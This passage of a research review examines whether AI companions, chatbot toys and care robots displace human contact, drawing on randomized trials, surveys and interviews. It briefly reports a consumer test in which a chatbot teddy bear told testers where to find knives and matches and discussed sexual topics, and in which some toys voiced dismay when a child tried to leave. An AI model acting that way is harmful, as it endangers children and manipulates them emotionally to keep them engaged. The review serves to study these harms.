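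Studies without random assignment sometimes find that services replace more of the care families give. Mark Stabile, Audrey Laporte and Peter Coyte (2006) found that when Canadian provinces made more publicly funded home care available, people used more of it and received less care from relatives. In Europe, Martina Brandt, Klaus Haberkern and Marc Szydlik (2009) found that adult children in countries with more services were less likely to give their parents intensive physical care, but more likely to help with tasks such as housework and paperwork. Families seem to have handed over the most demanding care while continuing to help in other ways.

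These results are a reason to worry less that any outside help drives relatives away. But they apply only partly to machines, because a paid carer is also a person. If relatives gave one hour less for every ten hours of paid care, the older person would still gain nine hours of human company. If relatives cut back in the same proportion in response to ElliQ's 23 minutes a day, its user would lose about 14 hours of their company a year and gain no human contact in return, unless the device led to some.

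The proportion could also be higher for companion machines. A home carer who washes and dresses someone's father leaves the son free to come for a chat, and the European results suggest that many children keep helping in lighter ways. A talking doll instead provides company, which is the main thing a son with no nursing duties has to give, so he may find it easier to believe that he isn't needed.

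Researchers could find out at little cost whether companion robots change how often people visit. Many care homes already ask visitors to sign in, so a trial that randomly assigned robots to homes could compare their visitor books over the following year. In private homes, researchers could ask relatives to keep a diary of calls and visits. Moyle and colleagues' trial, which included 28 care homes and used a plush toy for comparison, would have been very well suited to this question, but it didn't include visits as an outcome.

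### Parents looking at their phones

Young children also depend on other people's attention, and there is better evidence that a device can draw it away from them. In *Smart Phones and Child Injuries* (2017), the economist Craig Palsson noted that injuries to American children under five rose by 10% between 2005 and 2012. To test whether smartphones contributed, he used the spread of AT&T's 3G network, which reached some places before others, much as Olken used the mountains of Java. Injuries rose among young children as coverage arrived, but not among those aged 6 to 10. The increase was concentrated in activities where a parent's supervision matters.

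Palsson attributes the pattern to distracted parents, but he didn't observe any parents. His explanation is a good one, because it is hard to see how else smartphones would make playgrounds more dangerous for toddlers but not for their older siblings.

Jenny Radesky and colleagues (2015) gave 225 mothers and their children, who were about six, foods to try together and watched them. Nearly a quarter of the mothers took out a mobile device unprompted, and they started about 20% fewer spoken exchanges with their child than the other mothers. Mothers who talk less may be more likely to reach for a device, so the device may not account for the whole difference.

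A parent who spends ten minutes with an AI companion while supervising a child at a swimming pool could put the child in serious danger, but an hour after the child's bedtime does no harm. Neither study separated companionship from other phone use, and Palsson's data end long before ChatGPT was released. Still, it probably makes little difference to the child whether the parent is reading email or confiding in a chatbot.

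### Toys that talk back

Some companion machines are made for children. Anna Sosa (2016) tested an older generation of talking toys with 26 parents and their infants, aged 10 to 16 months. She recorded each pair playing at home with electronic toys that produced words and songs, with traditional toys such as blocks, and with books. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional ones and 67 with books.

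The same parents used all three, so differences between parents can't explain the gap. They were in the room and supposed to be playing, but they talked less when the toy was talking. This is the clearest evidence in this area that a machine's speech can replace a person's, although the sessions were short and the sample was small.

Toys with a built-in chatbot can say far more than those in Sosa's study, and can hold a conversation. Independent tests have so far focused on safety. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail, and its maker then suspended sales. Some toys also expressed dismay when a tester said it was time to leave. This finding is more relevant to human contact, because a small child may believe the toy is disappointed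 and stay with it.

In 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson at the University of Cambridge reported on young children playing with a chatbot toy called Gabbo. The toy often misunderstood the children, responded badly when they expressed feelings, and handled pretend play and play with other people poorly. A toy that works best with one child at a time gives a parent or sibling less reason to join in. Better speech recognition could fix some of these problems, but it might also make the toy so absorbing that nobody else feels a need to play with the child.

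These studies didn't follow families long enough to show whether parents talk or play less with a child who owns an AI toy. Researchers could measure this by giving the toy to some families at random and leaving Sosa's recorders running for several weeks. They would also need to know what the toy replaced. When a father hands it over so that he can cook dinner, his daughter loses very little if he would otherwise have put on a cartoon, but much more if he would have let her stir the sauce.

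## Trials that assigned people to talk with a chatbot

Unlike the nursing home residents and toddlers in those studies, most adults who confide in a chatbot chose to do so, and they may differ from adults who don't. Since 2023, several teams have addressed this selection problem by randomly assigning people to talk with a chatbot. How much we can learn about opportunity cost from their trials depends heavily on what the other participants did with the same time.

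### Fifteen minutes of relief

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that the researchers had described as a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

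Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who chatted with the companion and by 7.1 among those who chatted with a person. It rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing and fell by 3.1 among those who watched YouTube, though that fall could be due to chance. The biggest fall, 9.9 points, was among people who thought the AI was human. Only 37% of the people assigned to that group believed this, and the researchers left out the others, so those who remained may have been unusual.

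The companion did about as well as a person in this experiment, but the person was a stranger doing paid online tasks, and they chatted only by text. A friend might have done much better. The groups were also small, with 54 people chatting to the companion and 46 to a person, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of several points between them. The small groups also make it weak evidence that a companion does better than YouTube.

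In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared the companion with two colder chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, but by only 2.1 with an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional. It didn't fall at all with a chatbot that would only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People felt more "heard" by the companion (71 points out of 100) than by the formal assistant (25), and the researchers' analysis suggests that feeling heard accounted for most of the difference in loneliness.

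They also ran a week-long trial. One group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat, while a comparison group just rated their loneliness once a day. On average, loneliness fell by 5.9 points during a chat. On most days, people who had just finished chatting were less lonely than the comparison group.

There is little sign that this relief lasted until the next day. Before chatting, people with the companion had an average loneliness score of 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 without it. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in.

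The title *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* is broader than the paper's evidence. The abstract of the journal version (2026) describes the week's results as "momentary reductions in loneliness", and the researchers limit their conclusion to "the time scales of a day and a week" in a passage quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They didn't record whether people went on to call or see anyone after a chat.

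### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or about anything the person liked). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

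By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Measuring loneliness alone would have made the month look beneficial. But every group used ChatGPT, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The differences between the groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and those assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything. These figures compare people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, which loses some of the protection of random assignment. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged only 4.4, so a comparison at six minutes matches typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users who typed.

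Heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, people scored about 0.03 points higher on loneliness and 0.05 points lower on a socialising scale from 0 to 5.

Random assignment can show how people would fare if a company gave them a voice chatbot instead of a text one. Participants chose how long to talk, so the usage results show which people ended up lonelier, but not whether talking less would have made them less lonely.

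Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this can't account for events during the month. If a woman's boyfriend left her in the second week, she might talk to ChatGPT more, see fewer friends and end the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped her. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how long each person talks to the chatbot, perhaps five minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

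Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. If a fifth of that time would otherwise have gone to other people, as in the earlier example, participants lost an average of about one minute of human contact a day. A questionnaire about socialising would be very unlikely to detect a loss that small.

### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or, in the control group, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done it.

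Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ clearly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friendships, family relationships and belonging. The groups also gave similar answers about how their daily activity had affected their relationships.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. The trial would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

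The choice of word games also limits what the trial can show about displacement. Someone playing Wordle is no more available to their family than someone texting Replika. If the ten minutes came out of time with other people, both groups lost the same amount, and comparing them would hide the loss. The trial therefore tests whether Replika is worse for relationships than another solitary pastime, and it found no sign of that.

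The groups did differ in one way after one week and again after two. People using Replika expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. If a companion satisfied the need for company, this wish should have weakened. But the difference was gone by the last day, and people who want company don't always go and find it.

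### Seeing the chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano also examined why some participants reported that Replika had a larger effect on their social lives than others did. They asked participants how conscious and humanlike Replika seemed, and whether it could feel things like pain or love. People who wanted more company at the start tended to see it as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report a larger effect on their social interactions and relationships (0.52), and were more likely to describe that effect as positive.

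The researchers suggest that people who attribute a mind to a chatbot respond to it as they would to another person. Habits they practise with the chatbot might carry over to their friends and family. This could help a shy person or lead someone to expect that friends will never need anything.

However, the reported effect comes from participants' own ratings of how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, and people who had grown fond of it may have overestimated its benefits. Seeing Replika as humanlike had no clear link with scores on the separate social health scale.

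The word-game players' answers are another reason for doubt. Some players attributed humanlike qualities to the games, and those who did so more strongly tended to report larger effects on their relationships, though this link was weaker than for Replika. Wordle probably did little for anyone's friendships, so some people may simply give higher ratings to whatever a survey asks about. That would produce part of the Replika pattern too.

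### Texting a classmate instead

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, chosen at random. Others texted Sam, an AI chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

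Only the students who texted another student were less lonely after the two weeks, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an account by the University of British Columbia, where Li and Dunn work. Texting Sam eased loneliness no more than keeping a journal did. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both groups that texted exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, so the students in human pairs didn't benefit just because they had chatted more.

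Students did feel less bad after texting Sam than after writing in the journal. This fits the findings of De Freitas and colleagues, whose participants felt better straight after a chat but didn't seem less lonely the next day.

Of all these trials, this one gives the most direct estimate of opportunity cost, because it compares two uses of the same few minutes. The opportunity cost of texting Sam depends on what the student would otherwise have done. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses the drop in loneliness that texting the classmate would have brought, while one who texts Sam instead of writing in a journal gives up no such benefit.

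The trial also covers people whom surveys of users leave out, because both students in a pair were participants and each kept the other company. If one had switched to Sam, the other would have lost a partner too. Assuming that both benefited equally from texting, their combined loss would have been twice that of the student who switched.

But the researchers provided the classmate, and most lonely students don't have a willing partner and a reason to write to them every day. The comparison is more useful to a university deciding how to help new students, because the university could pair them up for very little money.

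Two weeks of texting with another student may also have led to more human contact after the trial, which a loneliness score on day 15 would not reflect. Petrova reports that a third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details, while very few of those with Sam kept chatting to it. A classmate can also invite someone to a study group, where they may meet other people.

It is less clear why the students did better with a person. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for any companion with no needs of its own. But the trial didn't test it, because it didn't vary how much support students could give.

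Another difference between Sam and the classmates was that the students in each pair met briefly in person before they started texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. If it couldn't, a chatbot with a better memory might have reduced loneliness more. However, the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial did remember earlier chats, and its benefits don't seem to have lasted either.

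Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they had plenty of other people to meet. Dunn thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults.

### More dinners alone in France

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a trial that could detect a loss of human contact. They asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, and let the others carry on as usual. The conversations could therefore replace anything in a participant's day, including time with friends. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, about half in each group.

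The people who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

This is the strongest evidence from these trials that AI companionship displaces human contact. The conversations probably didn't displace it just by taking up time, since a chat might last ten minutes and dinner with friends often lasts more than an hour. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", which could make people less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, people can lose more time with others than they spend with the chatbot.

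The harm may have come from the subject of the conversations rather than from the AI. Only one group had to discuss something personal every day, and people who wrote about their worries in a diary for 28 days might also have become gloomier and gone out less. A third group that kept a diary would have helped separate these explanations. In Fang and colleagues' trial, both groups used ChatGPT, and people assigned personal topics also ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics.

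Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for a study may start to notice how often they eat alone. But it is easier to count dinners than to rate feelings, so this result is harder to dismiss than the one on loneliness.

### Why the results differ

These trials seem to contradict one another, but they measured loneliness at different times and compared chatbots with very different things.

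| Trial | What the chatbot was compared with | Length | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | A stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | 15 minutes | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | A daily questionnaire | 7 days | Fell during each chat, with little sign of lasting relief |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the same chatbot | 28 days | Differed very little between versions |
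| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | No clear difference |
| Li and colleagues | A fellow student or a journal | 14 days | Fell only with a fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | 28 days | Rose |

The biggest apparent conflict between the trials comes from when they asked their questions. De Freitas and colleagues found relief when they asked people how they felt straight after a chat. The trials that lasted two weeks or more asked about loneliness in general, and none that compared chatbot users with people who didn't use one found that the chatbot reduced it. Both findings can be true, because each chat can bring brief relief without making someone less lonely over the longer term.

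The length of the trials may also explain why a chatbot matched a stranger in one and did worse than a classmate in another. The stranger had 15 minutes and no prospect of a second conversation, while the classmates had two weeks to get to know each other and lived close enough to meet.

The harm in France is also consistent with the lack of any clear effect from Replika. If everyone in the French trial answered the final survey, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, a ninth of the smallest effect that Guingrich and Graziano's trial could reliably detect. Their smaller trial would probably miss an effect of 0.1 that the French trial would easily detect. The comparison groups also differed. Those in the French group could spend the time with other people, while those in the Replika trial had to spend it on a word game.

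On balance, a daily chat with an AI seems to make people feel better for a short time and to do little or nothing to make them less lonely over a month. The evidence on whether it makes them lonelier comes mostly from one large trial, which needs repeating with a comparison group whose members also reflect on their problems every day.

### What short trials with new users miss

People in these trials spent far less time with chatbots than some users choose to. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder chatbots had people talk for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday. The share of time taken from other people probably grows with use, so multiplying the effects of five minutes a day by 36 wouldn't give the effects of three hours.

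Fang and colleagues also mostly observed the first month of a relationship, since about 72% of the people who finished their trial had never used a companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe earlier studies with conflicting results about what happens after people get used to a chatbot. In a study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. But in a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked to newer chatbots such as ChatGPT became more attached to them. Friendships also take time to fade, and a friend may not stop calling until after several months of unanswered messages.

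Many participants wouldn't have chosen to use a companion. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. Only 6 of the 65 Replika users who replied (9%) were still using it. Even serious harm to those few people would barely change the group's average. If Replika raised their loneliness by half a standard deviation during the trial and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A trial of this size would have almost no chance of detecting that, or an equally large benefit to the same people.

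The schedule was also artificial. Participants had to talk every day, while a typical user might open a companion after an argument or when they can't sleep. Requiring daily use could hide benefits for people who use a companion only when they need one, or harm if they would otherwise have called a friend at those moments.

Surveys that follow people for a year, like the one described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, can include habitual users, but they don't assign anyone to use a chatbot. A trial could reach some of the same people by recruiting those about to sign up for a companion and paying a randomly chosen half to wait three months. The researchers could then count calls and visits in both groups, and ask a few of each participant's friends to do the same.

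## Companion-app users followed over months

Unlike most people in those trials, users of Character.AI chose a companion for themselves. The site lets people chat with characters that they or others have created, from cartoon heroes to therapists and boyfriends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the site. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

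### Who goes there for company

Only 11.8% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the site. But 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots, and 93% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation that an AI classifier counted as companionship. Some of this apparent companionship was probably fiction. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the shared sessions, and someone role-playing a romance may want a good story more than company.

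People whose network of close friends and relatives was one standard deviation smaller were only about 3 percentage points more likely to say they came mainly for companionship. Network size had no clear link with how intensively people used the site. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to come mainly for companionship, contrary to the common image of users as lonely single men.

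### Disclosure and wellbeing at a single point in time

The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging, and averaged the answers on a seven-point scale. People who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used the site just as intensively.

Intensive users in general scored higher, by about 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. The intensity scale includes questions about how much time people spend with their chatbots and whether they are proud to tell others about them. A cheerful person may be more inclined to say yes to the question about pride, so the result doesn't show that more chatting made users happier.

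Zhang and colleagues report that companionship had a stronger link with low wellbeing among heavy users. Their figures suggest that this is because wellbeing rose with intensity of use among people who came for other reasons, while heavy and light users who came for companionship had about the same wellbeing. The difference disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead of their stated main reason.

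Willingness to confide was more clearly linked to wellbeing. Among people who came mainly for companionship, those who were one standard deviation more willing to share personal matters scored about 0.3 points lower on wellbeing. Between friends, by contrast, opening up usually goes with better wellbeing. About 61% of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress, and 18% touched on suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more of it to talk about, so low wellbeing could easily explain why they confided more.

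### A year later

A single survey can't separate such explanations from selection, so most of the same team followed users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the first survey, average reported daily use fell between the answers "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes", several times the five minutes that participants averaged in Fang and colleagues' trial.

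People who used the site intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later (a standardised effect of 0.43). They also came to use it more for companionship (0.32) and to confide in it more (0.28), so someone who arrives for an adventure game may end up talking about their marriage. But about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using the site.

More engaged users of the site reported spending less time face to face with other people, with effects of −0.17 for intensity, −0.15 for confiding and −0.14 for companionship. An effect of −0.17 would put a user one standard deviation above average in intensity at about the 43rd percentile for time with people, instead of the 50th.

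People who spent less time with others also had lower wellbeing, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Multiplying the two links gives the part of the relationship between use and wellbeing that runs through human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is a third the size of the mood change from leaving Facebook. According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between companion use and low wellbeing, but this overstates the result. After the researchers accounted for time with people, links of −0.05 to −0.06 remained, more than twice as large as the part explained by time with people. The remaining links weren't statistically significant, which makes them uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero.

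A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. Suppose one user spent three hours a day with others before she started using a companion app and now spends one. Another has always spent one hour, and started using the app to fill his evenings. Both would give the same answers in the second survey, but only the first lost any human contact. The question also counted time with colleagues and classmates, so someone who lost an office job might report both less time with people and more time chatting with a companion.

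The results are therefore consistent with displacement, but they would look much the same if people with little company simply used Character.AI more.

### The missing link from early use to later wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that companions gradually harmed their users. Once they accounted for how much people were using the site at the end of the year, those who were heavily engaged at the start were not clearly worse off than others who began equally happy. The effects of early use were only −0.03 to −0.04 and could easily be due to chance.

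This doesn't show that the companions are harmless, because early use might do harm by leading to continued use, an effect the analysis counts separately. This indirect effect was statistically significant, at −0.02 to −0.03. But the estimate relies on the link between use and wellbeing within the second survey, so it can't show whether use or low wellbeing came first. Someone having a miserable spring could chat more and also report low wellbeing as a result.

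The researchers also tried replacing use at the second survey with mixtures of earlier and later use. More use was still linked to lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. That would happen if recent use did the most harm, but also if people turned to the site when they were unhappy.

### Who didn't come back

About 63% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the paid-survey site where the researchers recruited them, and couldn't be contacted. More than 90% of those still on Prolific took part, so few seem to have refused because they disliked the subject.

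Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning for the second survey by about 37%, so the study lost many of the heavy users who matter most for opportunity cost. Happier people were also less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but some or all of that fall could be due to happier people leaving the sample.

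Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each person's chance of returning and adjusting the results. Such a correction is most convincing when it uses something that affects whether people return but is unrelated to their social lives. The best candidate was the number of Prolific tasks a person had completed, which strongly predicted returning. But someone who has completed thousands of online surveys may also spend much of the day alone at a screen.

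### Four surveys in one year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) has better evidence on whether AI companionship or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for 12 months and, according to the Association for Psychological Science, surveyed them four times. The sample wasn't limited to users of one companion app.

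The findings depend on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, more chatbot use didn't clearly predict less connection later, though feeling less connected did predict more chatbot use.

Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Chatbots may make people feel more isolated without weakening their relationships, at least within a year. The broader measure is also more stable, so a small change in it would be harder to detect. Or the result from the single question may be due to chance. Two measures and two directions make at least four tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one crossing the usual threshold for significance would be about 19%. The researchers call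 their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers tracked major life events such as break-ups and moves, which are an alternative explanation because they could make someone lonely and also lead them to use a chatbot. The researchers are less likely to have caught smaller events, such as a best friend getting a new boyfriend.

The finding that disconnected people turn to chatbots is the better supported of the two, and it is evidence against attributing the Character.AI results entirely to displacement. But it doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction, which appeared in the French trial Osmonbekov describes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* also reports that a randomly assigned break from AI assistants increased time with people.

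### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what people had already written on Reddit's public forums, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories or willingness to keep answering surveys. They found 3,451 people who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about Replika. They took each person's first post in any Replika forum as the date that person started using Replika, and collected everything the person wrote on Reddit for a year before and a year after.

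They compared these people with three other groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI.

To make the groups comparable, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given how often they posted, which words they used and how much distress they had expressed before the start date. They then matched people across the groups who had similar estimates and dropped those who had no good match, which left 1,984 Replika users.

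Matched people can still differ in ways the model doesn't capture, so the researchers also used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much each group changed:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

If lonely posts stay at 2% of what Replika users write from one year to the next, but fall from 2% to 1.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is an increase of half a percentage point, even though the Replika users didn't change. Subtracting each group's earlier level removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as a gloomier way of writing. The method assumes that without Replika, its users' share of lonely posts would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's.

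The real results for loneliness resemble this example. Yuan and colleagues estimate that Replika increased lonely posts by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. But the loneliness measure barely moved among Replika users (0.03), while it fell in all three other groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Replika users may therefore have missed an improvement that the others had, rather than become lonelier. The results for suicidal language are more worrying, because it rose among Replika users while it fell in the other groups.

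Matching alone may have produced some of the fall in loneliness. The researchers matched lonely Replika users with film fans whose posts were about as lonely, and those film fans may have been having an unusually bad year. A year later they would probably sound more like other film fans, even if Replika had no effect on anyone. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

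The start date is also unreliable. Someone might use Replika for a year before posting about it, so the "before" period would already include the companion. Some people may have first posted because something went wrong, such as when Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play and upset many users. And once people join a Replika forum, they write about companionship and feelings because that is what the forum is for, so their language could become more emotional without any change in their lives.

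Language is also only an indirect measure of human contact. The study's closest measure is how often people replied to others on Reddit compared with starting their own posts. This rose less among Replika users than among people in the forums about chatbots and voice assistants, but about as much as among people who didn't post about AI.

### Practice and withdrawal

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, some of whom described the kinds of gain and loss that the statistics can't separate. One man kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he practised on a fictional character who resembled her, which he said helped him get his thoughts in order. But a woman under 25, who was married or had a partner, had stopped seeing the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first but kept ending up in bed chatting with Replika.

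For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman described both effects. While studying for exams, she stopped joining calls with her friends and texted her companion every night until she fell asleep. She said its pep talks later gave her the confidence to approach people when she started college, where she made many good friends. She called the relationship "a trial run". Because the displacement came during her exams and the supplementation came at college, a single survey would have recorded only one of them.

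Another participant said that after a chat she felt she had gotten her "socialization for the day" without bothering anybody. This is what would happen if loneliness worked like hunger and the companion satisfied it. Several participants also took their troubles to an AI because they didn't want to bore or burden their friends. Some of those friends may have been relieved, but others would probably have liked to know, and might have felt freer to bring up their own troubles.

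Some of the drawbacks clearly affected other people. One woman said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". The woman who had got her socialising done for the day also found it harder to comfort others, because she had got used to being comforted without doing the same in return. But she had become more patient when people lost their temper with her, which she said she had learned from the companion.

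The interviews also show how spending time with other people can reduce the use of AI companions. One woman took up an AI boyfriend after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. In a survey like the one by Zhang and colleagues, people like her would contribute to a link between low app use and plenty of human company, although she began seeing more of her friends before she deleted the app.

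Neither set of interviews shows how common any of this is. Both teams recruited largely through online communities for companion users, which would tend to miss people who tried a companion and lost interest. The participants were also explaining their own lives after the fact, and a shy student who made friends at college might have made them without the companion.

### Isolated and well-connected users

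Averages may hide opposite effects in different people. In a September 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", three researchers in Singapore argue that the people with the most human support stand to gain the most. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they reason that well-connected people use a companion to add to their relationships, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use it as a replacement, get less practice with others and gradually lose their social skills. The researchers call this pattern "rich-get-richer", as Kraut and colleagues did in their study of the early internet.

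Their article offers a framework and no new data. The evidence backs its premise that people with less support are more likely to turn to AI for company. Zhang and colleagues found this on Character.AI, although the difference was small, and Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

The claim that isolated people then fare worse has much less support. On Character.AI, the gap in wellbeing between people who came for companionship and other users was about the same whatever the size of their offline network. The researchers tested for a meaningful difference in that gap and, by their own standard, ruled it out. Chatbot companionship didn't seem to make up for having few friends or to do extra harm to people who had few.

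In the paper's figures, each standard deviation of intensity of use went with about 0.36 points more wellbeing for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the university where most of the team works, says the opposite, that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with smaller networks. The researchers describe their result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but it fits equally well with the idea that isolated people get more out of chatbots.

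*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* sets out a "social compensation" account, in which people with few confidants may value an extra conversation more than people with many. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study can't show what would have happened without Replika, but if even a few of the thirty were right, they benefited enormously.

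Opportunity cost helps explain why both sides can sound right. Suppose a well-connected woman spends four hours a day with other people, and an hour with an AI companion takes 12 minutes of that. She loses 5% of her human contact. An isolated man spends only 20 minutes a day with others, so his hour with a companion mostly replaces television and takes 5 minutes from people. That is less than half the time she loses, but a quarter of his human contact. He may also lose the chance to meet someone new, which wouldn't show up in a count of minutes for a long time.

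Zhang and colleagues point out that when users turn away from other people, those people lose company too. If the isolated man's lost 5 minutes were a chat with an equally isolated neighbour, she also loses a quarter of her day's company.

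## Two weeks without ChatGPT

Surveys of companion-app users can't show how those people would spend their time without the app. One way to find out is to take an AI away and see what people do instead. Dora Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the Character.AI surveys, did this between May and July 2026 in an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. But their 625 American participants were ChatGPT users, and about 85% named productivity as their main use. Only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection.

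Zhao, quoted in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), studied these users because companionship is a small fraction of what people do with AI assistants, and nobody had settled how the more mundane uses affect wellbeing.

### How the break worked

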